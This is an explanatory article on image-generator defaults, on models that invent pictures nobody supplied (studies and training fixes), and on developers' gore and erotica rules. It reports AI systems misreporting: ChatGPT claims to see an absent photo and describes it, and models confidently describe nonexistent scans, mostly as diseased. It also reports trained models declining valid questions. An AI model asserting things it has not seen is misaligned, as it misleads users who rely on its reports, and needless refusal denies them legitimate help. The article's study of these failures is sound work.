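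OpenAI later tested for this error using prompts that imply people's demographics without stating them, such as "the founding fathers". According to its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the people pictured matched expectations 92 percent of the time with DALL-E 3 and 97 percent with its successor, 4o image generation. If a user explicitly asks for different people, OpenAI expects the model to comply, even if the result is historically inaccurate.

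According to the same document, DALL-E 3 was still far from the variety OpenAI wanted: for prompts about individuals, such as "a doctor", 90 percent of the people it drew were white and 86 percent were men. For 4o image generation, the figures were 67 and 79 percent. OpenAI added that its data don't imply a single "correct" balance. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 contains no such figures and no test for historical errors.

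### Three standards for a default

Calling a default wrong requires a standard. A developer could try to match the world, match the training data, or spread people evenly across categories. If nine in ten nurses were women, for example, a developer matching the world would show women in nine of every ten pictures of nurses, while one splitting the pictures evenly between women and men would show women in five.

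| Standard | "A nurse" | "A soldier in 1943" |
|---|---|---|
| Match the world | Nine women in ten, if the comparison is with working nurses | Almost always a man, whose appearance fits his army |
| Match the training data | Whatever mix appears in pictures with "nurse" in the caption | Whichever soldiers appear most often in captioned photos and film stills |
| Spread evenly | Five women in ten, with equal shares for each race | Five women in ten, with equal shares for each race in every army |

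One default is to **match the real population**. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) uses this standard and compares the people that image generators draw with US census figures, including those for particular occupations. Google's Imagen 4 Fast drew too few Black people for every prompt where their census share was above 5 percent.

Deciding which part of the world a default should match is difficult. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to invent a chief executive in the United States. Depending on the model, 77 to 100 percent of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0 percent of US chief executives and 49.8 percent of US residents, so a model that made half its chief executives women would match the population but not the profession. The study covers written characters, but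 the same question applies to pictures.

Zheng and colleagues argue against matching the demographics of the profession by default. The share of women among chief executives is partly a result of discrimination and barriers to promotion, and pictures of invented executives can be convincing without reproducing that share. They would instead match the local population, counting each resident equally. By that standard, about half of the nurses pictured should be men, even if nine in ten working nurses are women.

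The same rule would make about half the soldiers women in the 1943 prompt. Zheng and colleagues avoid this result by making an exception for historical reconstruction, where the purpose of the request may be to show the people who were there. So "match the world" can give reasonable results for both prompts, but only after someone decides what each picture is for.

**Matching the training data** seems to spare the developer from choosing a default because, as OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* notes, generative models are already trained to match that data, including its biases.

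But developers also choose the training data, which affects the default. OpenAI found that filtering out unwanted pictures created or amplified demographic biases in DALL-E 2. For DALL-E 3, it relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures, partly because the sexual pictures they removed were disproportionately of women. Suppose a collection contains 100 pictures of nurses, 90 of them women, and a filter removes 30 of the pictures of women because they are sexualized. Women are then in 60 of the remaining 70 pictures, so their share falls from 90 to 86 percent and the default changes, even though the developer made no decision about nurses.

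For the soldier, the training data would probably favor the armies that photographed and filmed the most, and whose pictures ended up online with captions. Most of the generated pictures might be historically plausible, but soldiers from less photographed armies would rarely appear. The standard gives no reason to consider this a fault.

Developers can choose to spread pictures of people evenly across categories of gender, age and skin tone. *EmergencyBias* (2026) compares seven image generators with this even distribution and finds that all seven deviate from it. An even spread requires no population data, and it gives a man who asks for a picture of a nurse a fair chance of seeing a male nurse.

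An even spread requires a list of categories, and the choice of list affects the result. With five racial categories, one of them Asian, a fifth of the nurses pictured will be Asian. If the developer splits that category into East Asian, South Asian and Southeast Asian, there are seven categories and three-sevenths of the nurses will be Asian. Zheng and colleagues raise this objection, and add that an even spread gives each member of a small group more weight than each member of a large one.

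For the soldier, the trouble comes from choosing features independently. Many kinds of people fought in 1943, so a varied set of pictures could be accurate. A realistic set would follow

p(army, race) = p(army) × p(race | army),

where the second factor depends on the army. An even spread replaces that factor with the same number for every race. If one picture in five shows a German uniform and there are five equally likely racial categories, then four-fifths of the German soldiers, or 16 percent of all the pictures, will belong to groups that were rare or absent in that army. Pictures like these caused the outrage over Gemini.

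A single picture of a nurse is acceptable under any of the standards, whether it shows a man or a woman, but a single picture of a soldier from 1943 can be historically wrong.

Producing the right mix is also a practical problem. Most users ask for one picture at a time, so a chat model that rewrites requests would have to choose at random, with the right odds, in each conversation. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) finds that language models do this poorly. One of its tasks is to write a single image prompt, choosing the person's sex and race with probabilities that match US census shares. A developer could instead have an ordinary program make the random choice and pass it to the chat model.

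Developers could also let users choose the standard. In *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), the user picks a target, such as an even spread across groups, the makeup of a region's population or their own mix. A language model then writes a separate prompt for each group, and Stable Diffusion generates images from these prompts. Users can also ask for a "demographically neutral" result, but the system still needs a target for this and uses an even spread unless the user changes it.

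## Requests that refer to a picture nobody supplied

If a user writes "restore this photo" but forgets to attach the photo, no default will produce a correct result, because the request refers to one particular picture that the system doesn't have. A request for "a nurse" is different, because the user gets a picture of a nurse whichever default the developer picks.

### How this differs from a vague request

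Many pictures satisfy a request for "a dog", and every detail the user adds rules some of them out. A restoration has to match the original photo, showing the same people in the same place without the scratches. If the original is missing, there is nothing to check the result against. A sharp portrait of somebody else's grandmother would be a different picture rather than a poor restoration of the user's photo.

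Remedies for vagueness therefore don't help when the picture is missing. A system can answer a vague request with several pictures that differ in whatever the request left open, but if the request refers to a missing picture, all of them would be wrong. Adding detail doesn't help either. "My grandparents on a beach in 1952" is a good request for a new picture, but the people in that picture won't be the user's grandparents.

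A picture can be missing in several ways, which are not equally hard to detect:

- The file is absent, because the user forgot it or the upload failed. Ordinary software can detect this by counting attachments.
- The file is blank. It counts as an attachment, but a simple program can still detect that every pixel is the same color.
- The file lacks the object that the request names, as when a user asks for the red car to be blue and the photo has no car. Detecting this takes a model that can recognize what a picture shows.

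Absent and blank files both count as missing inputs. The photo without a car is a related but different case, because the user did supply a picture and the system can at least return it unchanged.

### The missing photos of May and June 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 on April 21, 2026. Users soon began asking it to redraw an attached picture as the clumsiest possible doodle, a trend Gizmodo traced to a Korean user of Threads. Some people sent such requests without attaching a picture and got a drawing anyway. *Gemini's Nano Banana 2 can hallucinate images it was never given*, a post by the blogger Ludditus, collects examples from Gemini and ChatGPT.

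In one of these conversations, ChatGPT first replied that the request might violate its content rules. It then replied that it could see the picture clearly, and described a grey tabby cat in a fraying harness, sitting on a purple blanket with a pattern of stars. The system had not drawn anything yet, so the description must have come from the chat model rather than the image generator.

The same thing can happen with sound. In *Improving Trust*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a musician describes asking ChatGPT about a new version of a song before uploading the file. ChatGPT replied with a detailed critique of the melody, the production and the singer's confidence.

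The pictures that drew press attention came in June, after Kris Kashtanova posted on X that ChatGPT would "restore" a photo that nobody had attached. According to TechNews' *未上傳檔案也能無中生有怪圖？* (2026), a report from Taiwan, the request also told the model not to ask questions or ask for another upload. Users who tried it often got surreal photos. Digital Trends' *I asked ChatGPT to restore an image* (2026) took its headline from one result, a naked man with a fish's head.

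A reporter then tried both chatbots with no file and with a blank white image for Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*.

| Chatbot | No file attached | Blank white file attached |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Replied that there was no picture | Invented pictures, some of them "disgusting" |
| Gemini | Invented pictures, most of them odd but harmless | Returned the white picture |

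Gemini's third invented picture was so disturbing that Android Authority did not publish it. The reporter thought it seemed to border on the illegal.

The two systems failed in opposite conditions, so they probably don't share a single flaw. ChatGPT behaved as though it checked whether a file had arrived but not whether the file contained anything. It kept replying that there was no attachment even when the reporter insisted there was one. Gemini had no effective check for a missing file, but when it received a white rectangle, it made no changes. This is a guess, since neither company had explained the behavior when the article appeared.

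Other people had got pictures from ChatGPT without attaching a file. OpenAI may have changed something since then, or the outcome may vary between attempts. The reports can't establish whether either explanation is right. They also can't show how often such requests produce something disturbing, because people are more likely to share a picture of a man with a fish's head than one of a dull landscape.

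When challenged, ChatGPT called its picture "a hallucinated scene" and agreed that it should have pointed out that there was nothing to recover. Gemini told Ludditus that it sometimes acts on "a predicted context". These replies are weak evidence about the cause, because a chat model writes them in the same way as its other replies, and a user who has just complained is likely to get an apology and a plausible story. The replies also don't show what text the image generator received.

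The revised prompt would show whether the chat model made up the details of a photo and described them for the generator to draw, or passed on only the instruction to restore a photo, so that the generator had to supply the subject. OpenAI's interface for developers returns the revised prompt, but neither Ludditus nor Android Authority reported one.

### Whether the verb suggests a subject

Ludditus had also run a test, on May 1. He asked Gemini to redraw an attached picture in a childish style, with the fat cat afraid of the mouse, but attached no picture. Gemini drew a frightened calico cat and a tiny mouse, and the result was not disturbing.

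The verb "restore" carries information about the missing picture. People restore old photographs, which usually show people and are usually torn, stained or faded. A model that fills in a likely original might therefore start from a damaged portrait and put some of the damage on the person instead of the paper. "Redraw" has no such associations, and a request to redraw a picture in a childish style suggests a cartoon. This difference is not enough to conclude that "redraw" is a safe verb and "restore" a dangerous one.

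But the cat request also named a cat and a mouse. Together with the mood, those nouns left open only details such as the color of the fur, so Gemini could treat it as an ordinary underspecified request. Kashtanova's request named no subject, and this explains the difference between the results at least as well as the verb does. The requests also differed in whether they forbade questions, and many of the disturbing pictures came from ChatGPT rather than Gemini.

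A proper test would use one system and vary one thing at a time: the verb ("restore", "redraw", "brighten"), whether the request names a subject, and whether it forbids questions. Each version would need to be run dozens of times. If "brighten" produced fish-headed men as often as "restore", the choice of verb would not be the cause.

### Mirages in words

The grey tabby on the purple blanket was an example of a mirage, which is when a model confidently describes or answers questions about a picture that nobody gave it. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford introduced the term in *Mirage* (2026). They count an answer as a mirage if it describes visual details without expressing doubt or acknowledging that it rests on an assumption.

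They distinguish a mirage from a hallucination. A model that reports three cats in a photo of two has hallucinated a detail, but the photo exists and anyone can check it. In a mirage, the model invents the picture itself, and the rest of the conversation builds on it. The answer may still be correct if the question contains enough clues.

To measure how often this happens, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions, such as what type of fracture is visible in an X-ray, across 20 categories. They sent the questions to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with no pictures or other instructions. GPT-5 also checked each answer for signs of uncertainty or a mention of the missing picture, and any answer with neither counted as a mirage. On average across the categories, the tested models confidently described nonexistent pictures more than 60 percent of the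 time.

The models gave specific answers about the missing pictures. Gemini 3 Pro reported 98 people in a crowd and gave the number on a Texas license plate. When asked about a tissue sample, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle. When asked about an object in the sky, one model reported Saturn, another Mars and a third the Moon. These disagreements suggest that the models were inventing the content, since models recalling a well-known test picture would be more likely to agree.

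Asadi and colleagues then added a common instruction that tells the model to base its statements on the visual evidence. Most of the models now produced mirages 90 to 100 percent of the time. The instruction implies that a picture exists, and the models responded as if one did. A careful person would instead take it as a reminder to check that there was a picture.

To see what the imagined pictures showed, they also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a skin mole, a heart tracing, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a tissue slide, repeating each request with 200 random seeds. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common single results, but diseases were far more common in total, and they included heart attacks, melanoma and other cancers that need urgent action.

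This is good evidence that the model's imagined scans are not typical healthy ones, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret. The researchers used only one model, worded the request as if they had supplied a picture, and asked for a "final diagnosis", which people seldom request for a healthy mole. Asking only for a description might produce less severe findings overall.

Most of these experiments used the models' developer interfaces. Asadi and colleagues noticed that the consumer chat apps pointed out a missing picture more often, and they infer that the companies have added protection there. This fits ChatGPT's behavior when Android Authority sent it no file. Asadi and colleagues also found that they could defeat the protection.

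Models can behave differently when they are told that a picture is missing. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 multiple-choice questions without the pictures, sometimes with a note that the picture was missing and that it should guess. Its accuracy was generally lower with the note. On one general test covering 30 subjects, it did better without the note in 23 subjects and worse in five. The researchers suggest that the model answers in two different ways, cautiously when told to guess and more freely when it proceeds as though it had a picture. They did not examine the model's internal workings to check this.

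### Why a model fills in the picture

In October 2026, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues argued in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* that mirages result from the way developers train models to answer questions about pictures.

**Ignoring the picture costs little.** Each training example has a picture V, a question Q and a correct answer A. Training lowers the average loss, which measures how little probability the model gave to the correct answer:

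loss = average of −log p(A | Q, V).

The best loss that a model can reach by using the picture is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question and the picture are known. A model that ignores the picture can get down to H(A | Q), the uncertainty that remains after the question alone. The difference between the two,

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

is the information that the picture adds to the question.

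Suppose every question asks whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and the picture always settles it. If half the answers are yes, a model that ignores the pictures has a loss of 1 bit per question, compared with 0 for a model that reads them perfectly. If 95 percent of the answers are yes, the loss from ignoring the pictures is only about 0.29 bits, so training pushes the model much less strongly toward using them.

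The language part of the model is also trained on an enormous amount of text before training on pictures begins, so it is already good at predicting answers from questions alone. This leaves fewer errors for the visual part to learn from.

Models can often work out the answer to a real test question from its text alone. In experiments by Asadi and colleagues, leading models kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy without the pictures. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays, and it beat both the leading models and radiologists on new questions from the same collection. These results come from tests, and pictures may matter more in the much larger collections that companies train on.

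The training loss is an average over the training examples. If every example includes the right picture, the loss doesn't measure how the model answers when the picture is missing. Training then neither rewards nor penalizes an invented answer, and it doesn't teach the model to decline.

**The model fills the gap with likely pictures.** Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model behaves as if it averaged over the pictures that usually accompany such a question:

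p(a | q, no picture) = sum over v of p(a | q, v) × p̂(v | q).

Here a is an answer, q is the question, v is a possible picture, and p̂(v | q) is the probability of that picture given the question, as the model learned it in training. Statisticians call filling in missing data this way "imputation". The formula has the same form as the sum over breeds for "a dog", with the missing photo in place of the breed.

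They then simplify further by replacing the average with the single most likely picture. This works only if one kind of picture dominates. Suppose that 60 percent of the pictures that accompany questions about moles show melanoma and 40 percent show something harmless. Averaging would give melanoma in about 60 percent of the answers, while using only the most likely picture would give it every time. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses varied over its 200 repetitions, which looks more like averaging.

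**The picture a model fills in is likely to show something noteworthy.** People take and publish a picture because there is something to see in it. A medical collection contains more photos of suspicious moles than a random sample of skin would, and people who ask about a mole are usually worried about it. If the model fills in the missing picture based on this collection, the result will often show disease.

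Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. The point about the penalty for ignoring a picture is a theorem about ideal models, and the point about coverage follows from how the loss is defined. But a loss that doesn't constrain the model's behavior can't explain why the model invents a picture instead of, say, producing gibberish. The averaging formula would explain this, but it is an assumption. The claim about noteworthy pictures is consistent with the bias toward disease, but Ahmed and colleagues did not measure what any model's training pictures contained.

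The formula also leaves open whether anything like a picture exists inside the model. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose two kinds of mirage. The model either builds a false internal picture and answers from it, or answers from patterns in the text without forming one.

Ben-Levi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of two open models that had been given pictures, to separate answers that stayed much the same without the picture from answers that depended on it. On balanced pairs, where guessing would be right half the time, ordinary linear classifiers using the residual stream (the running set of activations that each layer adds to) were right 57 to 75 percent of the time. A classifier that compared the two members of each pair did much better, particularly on radiology questions with few clues in the text. The researchers take the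 differences between tests as a sign of two mechanisms, but leave to future work whether either one causes mirages.

### Training models to decline

If models invent pictures because their training never includes cases where the picture is missing, adding such cases should help. Ahmed and colleagues tried this with 3,000 questions, each shown four times: with the right picture, with an all-black picture, with a wrong picture of the same kind (another chest X-ray, for instance) and with a wrong picture of a different kind. The correct response to the last three was to decline. Before this training, a separate stage taught the visual part of the model to tell a question's own picture from others.

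Fifteen training runs applied the method to ten open models, some of them more than once with different random seeds. Each model was then tested on 1,000 new questions. Before training, the models answered as though the black or wrong picture supported the question in 45.0 to 88.2 percent of cases. Training lowered the rate in every run, to between 2.9 and 18.1 percent. On an outside test, one model's rate fell from 38.0 to 5.2 percent, and its accuracy on real pictures barely changed.

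The improvement depended heavily on what was wrong with the picture. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they studied most closely, the average over four runs was:

| Picture shown with the question | Mirages before | Mirages after |
|---|---|---|
| All black | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong picture, different kind | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong picture, same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |

A model can easily reject a black rectangle without reading the question, but to reject the wrong chest X-ray, it has to detect that the image doesn't show what the question is about.

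The drawback is false abstention, which means declining to answer when the right picture is there. For Qwen it rose from 2.6 percent to an average of 14.8 percent, with a range of 3.5 to 25.0 percent depending on the random seed. Runs with fewer mirages tended to decline more valid questions. The model with the lowest mirage rate in the study, 2.9 percent, had a false abstention rate of 44.3 percent. Developers can adjust this balance after training by making the first word of a refusal less likely. In one Qwen run, this cut false abstention from 29.2 to 10.0 percent and left mirages at about 10 percent.

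Another experiment tested the explanation more directly. Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen with different subsets of the examples, without the preliminary stage.

| Training examples | Mirages: black picture | Mirages: wrong, same kind | Mirages: wrong, different kind | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Right pictures only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
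| Right and black pictures | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Right pictures, some with unanswerable questions | 91% | 72% | 69% | 0% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

Further training on ordinary questions, each with its proper picture, made the model invent far more, as the explanation predicts. So a developer can worsen the problem simply by training a model to answer better. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions didn't solve the problem either. The model had to be shown bad pictures and trained to decline because of them.

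Without the refusal examples, the preliminary stage did not reduce mirages. On Qwen, it raised the overall mirage rate from 45.0 to 72.6 percent. Ahmed and colleagues had predicted that this stage would not be enough on its own, because it compares pictures with one another and does not teach the model what to do when none of them fits.

Instructions affected the mirage rate here too. When the researchers told the original Qwen model to answer directly, its rate doubled from 44.7 to 89.9 percent, while a fully trained version's rose only from 13.9 to 15.6 percent. Android Authority suspected that the strange pictures Kashtanova received were partly due to her request's ban on questions. The Qwen result makes that more plausible, although it concerns written answers rather than images.

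A developer could also leave the model unchanged and put a separate program in front of it to check whether the picture suits the question. On Qwen, the best such program stopped about as many mirages as the training did, at a similar rate of false abstention. But a filter can only discard answers, and the filtered model answered 38.4 percent of valid questions correctly, compared with 45.4 percent for the trained model and 55.2 percent for the original.

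The mirage rates in the study are probably too high, both before and after training. A judge model labeled the answers, and when people checked 420 of them, they found that it had labeled too many as mirages, though it ranked the versions of the tested model in the same order as they did. The tests used black pictures and wrong pictures, while the theory is about missing ones. A model that has learned to reject a black picture may not respond the same way when there is no file.

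### From describing pictures to making them

Neither Asadi and colleagues nor Ahmed and colleagues tested an image generator, so their results apply most directly to the chat model that writes the prompt. If that model describes a photo nobody supplied (a mirage), it can pass the invented details to the generator. Training the chat model to decline when a photo is missing might prevent this, but neither team measured whether it reduces the number of invented pictures.

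This step of the argument does not apply to generators that edit pictures. An editing model typically learns from an original picture, an instruction and the edited result. Most edits leave most of the picture unchanged, so a model that ignored the original would do very badly in training. The wording of a question about an X-ray may give away the answer, but "make the sky darker" reveals almost nothing about the rest of the photo. Training should therefore teach an editing model to rely on the original picture whenever there is one.

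The point about coverage applies only partly to image generators. Many of them both edit pictures and draw new ones from text. Their training includes millions of examples with no picture attached, and in every one the right response was to draw. It probably doesn't include editing instructions with nothing to edit. If a generator treats such an instruction as an ordinary prompt, it will draw something that looks like a restored photo. This may explain the June pictures better than a lack of training examples does.

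The averaging formula can be adapted for pictures:

p(result | instruction, no picture) = sum over v of p(result | instruction, v) × p̂(v | instruction).

Under this formula, the model restores the kind of photo that people usually want restored. That would mean mostly family portraits and wedding photos, but the pictures that made the news were strange ones. Either the formula is wrong for generators, or the strange pictures were a small minority that people shared widely. Editing models may also work badly when they have no picture to edit, since they produced poor pictures when researchers gave them no input at all.

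The step about noteworthy pictures is the least certain for image generators. Researchers found that the defaults in Midjourney and SDXL were mostly decorative. Whether training data explains the disturbing pictures is a separate question.

### Edits to something that isn't there

The best measurements on image generation cover requests where the picture exists but lacks the object named. *SpotEdit* (Ghazanfari, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested edits that use two pictures, such as replacing the red ball in the second picture with the toy car from the first. In about 40 percent of the 500 test cases, one of the pictures lacked the object it was supposed to contain. In those cases, the researchers expected the model to return the second picture unchanged.

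Another model checked whether the object that should have been absent appeared in the result. The table shows how often the object appeared for frames from synthetic and real videos.

| Model | Nothing to replace, synthetic | Nothing to replace, real | No replacement shown, synthetic | No replacement shown, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.2% | 91.7% | 75.5% | 72.0% |
| Emu2 | 82.7% | 84.0% | 54.0% | 72.5% |
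| OmniGen | 67.3% | 62.0% | 70.0% | 68.6% |
| UNO | 82.7% | 76.0% | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| BAGEL | 61.5% | 56.0% | 70.0% | 74.5% |
| OmniGen2 | 84.6% | 88.0% | 64.0% | 56.9% |

Every model failed more than half the time in every condition. Supplying a real photo doesn't prevent models from inventing details when the instruction assumes something false about the photo.

Having nothing to replace is a more serious problem than missing the replacement. If the first picture shows no toy car, the model can still draw its default toy car from the words, though it won't be the one the user meant. But the model has to decide where to put the car if the second picture has no ball. On real frames, GPT-4o failed 92 percent of the time when there was nothing to replace, compared with 72 percent when the replacement was missing.

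BAGEL did best when there was nothing to replace, and its results also stayed closest to the original pictures. Ghazanfari and colleagues credit its design, which uses a single model to both understand and generate pictures. A simpler reason may be that BAGEL generally changes less. In their ordinary editing tests, it preserved backgrounds better than the other models but was weaker at copying the object it was supposed to insert.

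Some of the failures may be errors by InternVL3-8B, the model that did the checking. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, the untrained version of this model answered questions about black or wrong pictures as though it had been given the right ones 70.7 percent of the time. When asked whether a picture contains a toy car, it may sometimes say yes when there isn't one.

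## What counts as graphic content and what developers' rules allow

Android Authority judged one of Gemini's invented pictures too disturbing to publish. But a picture can be disturbing without breaking a developer's rules, which mostly cover narrower things such as gore, explicit sex and harm to real people. OpenAI has allowed even some gore in a suitable context.

### Violence, gore and how a picture shows them

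Developers often treat violence and gore together. OpenAI counts them as one category in its safety tests for ChatGPT Images 2.5, and Google's *Policy guidelines* for the Gemini app put them under one heading. But a picture can show one without the other, since in ordinary usage violence is an act that hurts someone, while gore is visible damage to a body, such as blood, open wounds or exposed organs.

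| | No gore | Gore |
|---|---|---|
| **Violence** | Two duelists in silhouette, one of them falling | A soldier with an open wound, still under fire |
| **No violence** | A sleeping dog | A photo of heart surgery |

A graphic subject also differs from a graphic depiction. An artist can represent a massacre, a graphic subject, with a row of empty shoes, while a close-up of a finger cut in a minor kitchen accident may be hard to look at. A rule against graphic subjects would forbid the picture of the shoes and allow the close-up, and a rule against graphic depictions would do the opposite.

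OpenAI has mostly restricted how sexual content is depicted. In one of its examples, a user asks for a story about two people having sex on a train. The recommended reply keeps the characters and the sexual tension but leaves out explicit detail.

### OpenAI's rule on erotica and gore

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The first draft, from May 2024, grouped extreme gore with erotica, slurs and unsolicited profanity, according to Quartz. The version of October 27, 2025 has a specific rule for erotica and gore, under which the model should not produce erotica, "extreme gore", or scenes of illegal or non-consensual sex (OpenAI, 2025). The rule makes exceptions for science, history, news, art and other settings "where sensitive content is appropriate".

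OpenAI did not define "extreme gore". The word "extreme" implies that some gore is acceptable in any context, but OpenAI doesn't say how much. Both of the rule's worked examples are about sex. OpenAI did not define erotica either. After its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in October 2025 about allowing erotica for adults, a user on the company's forum asked in *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No* what would count as erotica.

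The rule applies equally to text, sound and pictures, but it can be harder to follow in a picture. A novelist can write that a soldier lost an arm without describing the injury, but a picture of the same soldier has to show something at the shoulder, whether a bandage, an empty sleeve or a wound. An image generator therefore has to choose how graphic to be even when the request doesn't specify it.

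The Model Spec also ranks instructions by authority. The rule on erotica and gore is at the second-highest level, called "system". OpenAI can change it for a particular product or age group, but users and outside developers cannot override it. OpenAI could therefore allow the "grown-up mode" that many users and developers had asked for. In 2025, it was exploring ways to permit erotica and gore in age-appropriate contexts while still forbidding sexual deepfakes (fake sexual pictures of real people) and revenge porn.

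On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the document, organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and found them similar "philosophically and practically". That judgment covers the whole document, so the wording on gore may still have changed. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The two examples in the 2025 rule have the same weakness.

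### Rules about pictures and rules about users

OpenAI's Model Spec describes what a model should produce, while the company's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, describe what customers may do. The policies don't mention gore. They prohibit using OpenAI's services for violence, sexual violence, threats, non-consensual intimate content, or the promotion of suicide and self-harm. Someone who draws a bloody battle for a comic book is depicting violence rather than using the service for it, so the ban on violence doesn't seem to apply.

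Three other parts of the usage policies do affect graphic pictures:

- Nobody may use the services to expose minors to age-inappropriate content, such as graphic violence.
- Nobody may use a person's likeness without consent in a way that could make people think the picture is real.
- Nobody may use the services for deceit, fraud or impersonation.

The likeness rule mentions photorealistic images and voices, so it matters more for pictures than for text. When OpenAI launched 4o image generation in March 2025, it already described particularly strong safeguards against nudity and graphic violence for conversations that included a picture of a real person.

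Google writes its guidelines as limits on Gemini's output. Its stated goal is for Gemini to be as helpful as possible while avoiding outputs that could cause "real-world harm or offense". Offense is broader than harm, since a grotesque picture that injures nobody could still offend the person who receives it.

xAI took the other approach. The December 2024 version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* let people use the service as they saw fit if they obeyed the law, didn't harm anyone and respected the company's guardrails. Its examples of illegal use included sexualizing or exploiting children. Under a rule of this kind, two users could ask for the same bloody picture and only the one who used it to threaten somebody would be in breach.

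Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have less control over how they are used after release, but they can still choose the training data. Stability AI, which developed Stable Diffusion, commits in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* to avoiding training data with a known risk of containing child sexual abuse material, or to reducing that risk. The document also warns that some models can combine concepts they learned separately, such as adult sexual content and innocent pictures of children. Removing abuse material from the training data may therefore not be enough to stop a model from producing new material.

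### Reasons to limit graphic pictures

**Unwilling viewers.** Some people will see a graphic picture without having chosen to. OpenAI addressed this directly in Sora, its former video app, which had a public feed. According to OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, the company removed realistic graphic violence and sexual acts from the feed to keep it suitable for a broad audience. This was in addition to its rules on what people could create. (The app closed on April 26, 2026, as OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) notes.)

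One objection is that in a private conversation, only the person who made the request sees the picture. If that person later posts it, the site that hosts it can apply its own rules. This is a good objection when the user asked for a graphic picture, but not when the user expected a restored family photo and got a graphic picture instead.

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles to its Model Spec for users aged 13 to 17. Its *Model Release Notes* list less exposure to potentially harmful content among the things teenagers benefit from. *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes extra care with graphic or explicit content, both for users who say at sign-up that they are under 18 and through parental controls.

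A system often doesn't know how old its user is. If it relies on the ages people report, it will miss children who lie, but applying the teenage rules to everyone would deny adults pictures that may be suitable for them. Even a known age doesn't settle every case, since a 16-year-old may be studying trench warfare. OpenAI wants its models to avoid both condescending to teenagers and treating them as adults, which leaves much to the model's judgment.

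A graphic picture of an identifiable person can humiliate that person or distress their relatives. Quartz's article on OpenAI's first draft mentions the fake sexual pictures of Taylor Swift that had spread online. But a strict rule against showing real victims would make well-documented atrocities harder to illustrate than invented ones. A developer could reduce this problem by restricting realistic pictures of named people while allowing, for example, a painting of anonymous soldiers.

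**Deception.** OpenAI acknowledges that, without safeguards, the greater realism of ChatGPT Images 2.5 could make fake pictures of real people, places and events more convincing. This is a good reason to be careful with realistic pictures, but it has little to do with gore. A photo of a dented bumper could support a false insurance claim just as well as a photo of an injured driver. To address deception without restricting what a picture shows, OpenAI attaches information about the picture's origin to the file and embeds an invisible watermark.

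### Reasons to permit them

Painters and filmmakers have long shown suffering, and a rule against all gore would exclude a lot of serious art. But almost any generated picture could count as art, so the rule would restrict very little if asking for "a painting" were enough to qualify for the artistic exception. OpenAI partly addresses this by limiting the exception to contexts where sensitive content is "appropriate", but it doesn't explain how a model should decide that.

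**Education.** When OpenAI relaxed its image rules in March 2025, Jang (2025), who led the company's work on model behavior, discussed swastikas in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. Jang recognized that such symbols carry a painful history but argued that banning them completely could erase meaningful conversations. The same argument applies to pictures of war. However, a generated photo of a historical massacre isn't evidence of what happened, and students may remember a face or a building that the model made up. This is less of a problem with a labeled diagram, which a teacher can check against a textbook.

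Willison (2025) quotes Jang's view that employees of AI companies shouldn't be the "arbiters" of what people may create. Adults can already choose violent films and novels, and it is unclear why a company should make that choice for them when they use an image generator.

The forum post *OpenAI’s NSFW policy* welcomes OpenAI's interest in adult content but describes models with no limits as unpleasant to use, because "it's easy to overstep your own boundaries and get hurt". The post is about conversations, but its point may apply even more to pictures, because a viewer sees a picture all at once and can't stop partway through, as a reader can with a disturbing story. People also can't fully consent to details they left the model to choose.

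### Five test requests

The 2025 wording of OpenAI's rule is specific enough to test on particular requests. Its application is fairly clear for a battlefield painting and a surgical diagram, but much less clear for the other three requests.

A battlefield painting clearly has an artistic context and probably a historical one. Smoke, fallen horses and some blood would be acceptable under almost any reading of the rule. If the user wants severed limbs in the foreground, the model has to decide whether the gore is extreme and, if so, whether the artistic context justifies it. The rule provides no test for either question, and it doesn't distinguish a loose oil sketch from a painting that looks like a photograph.

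Other rules can apply depending on the painting's purpose. OpenAI forbids content that praises violent extremist groups, with exceptions for factual or critical discussion. That rule has the highest level of authority, and artistic quality would not make a recruitment poster for such a group acceptable. The usage policies would matter if somebody presented a realistic picture of a recent battle as news.

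A **surgical diagram** has a graphic subject but usually doesn't depict it graphically. Clean outlines, flat colors and labels show where a surgeon cuts, with little gore. If the user wants a realistic view of an open chest, the scientific exception should cover it. In one of OpenAI's two examples, refusing to answer a factual question about sexual intercourse counts as a violation. Refusing to draw a surgical diagram would be a similar mistake.

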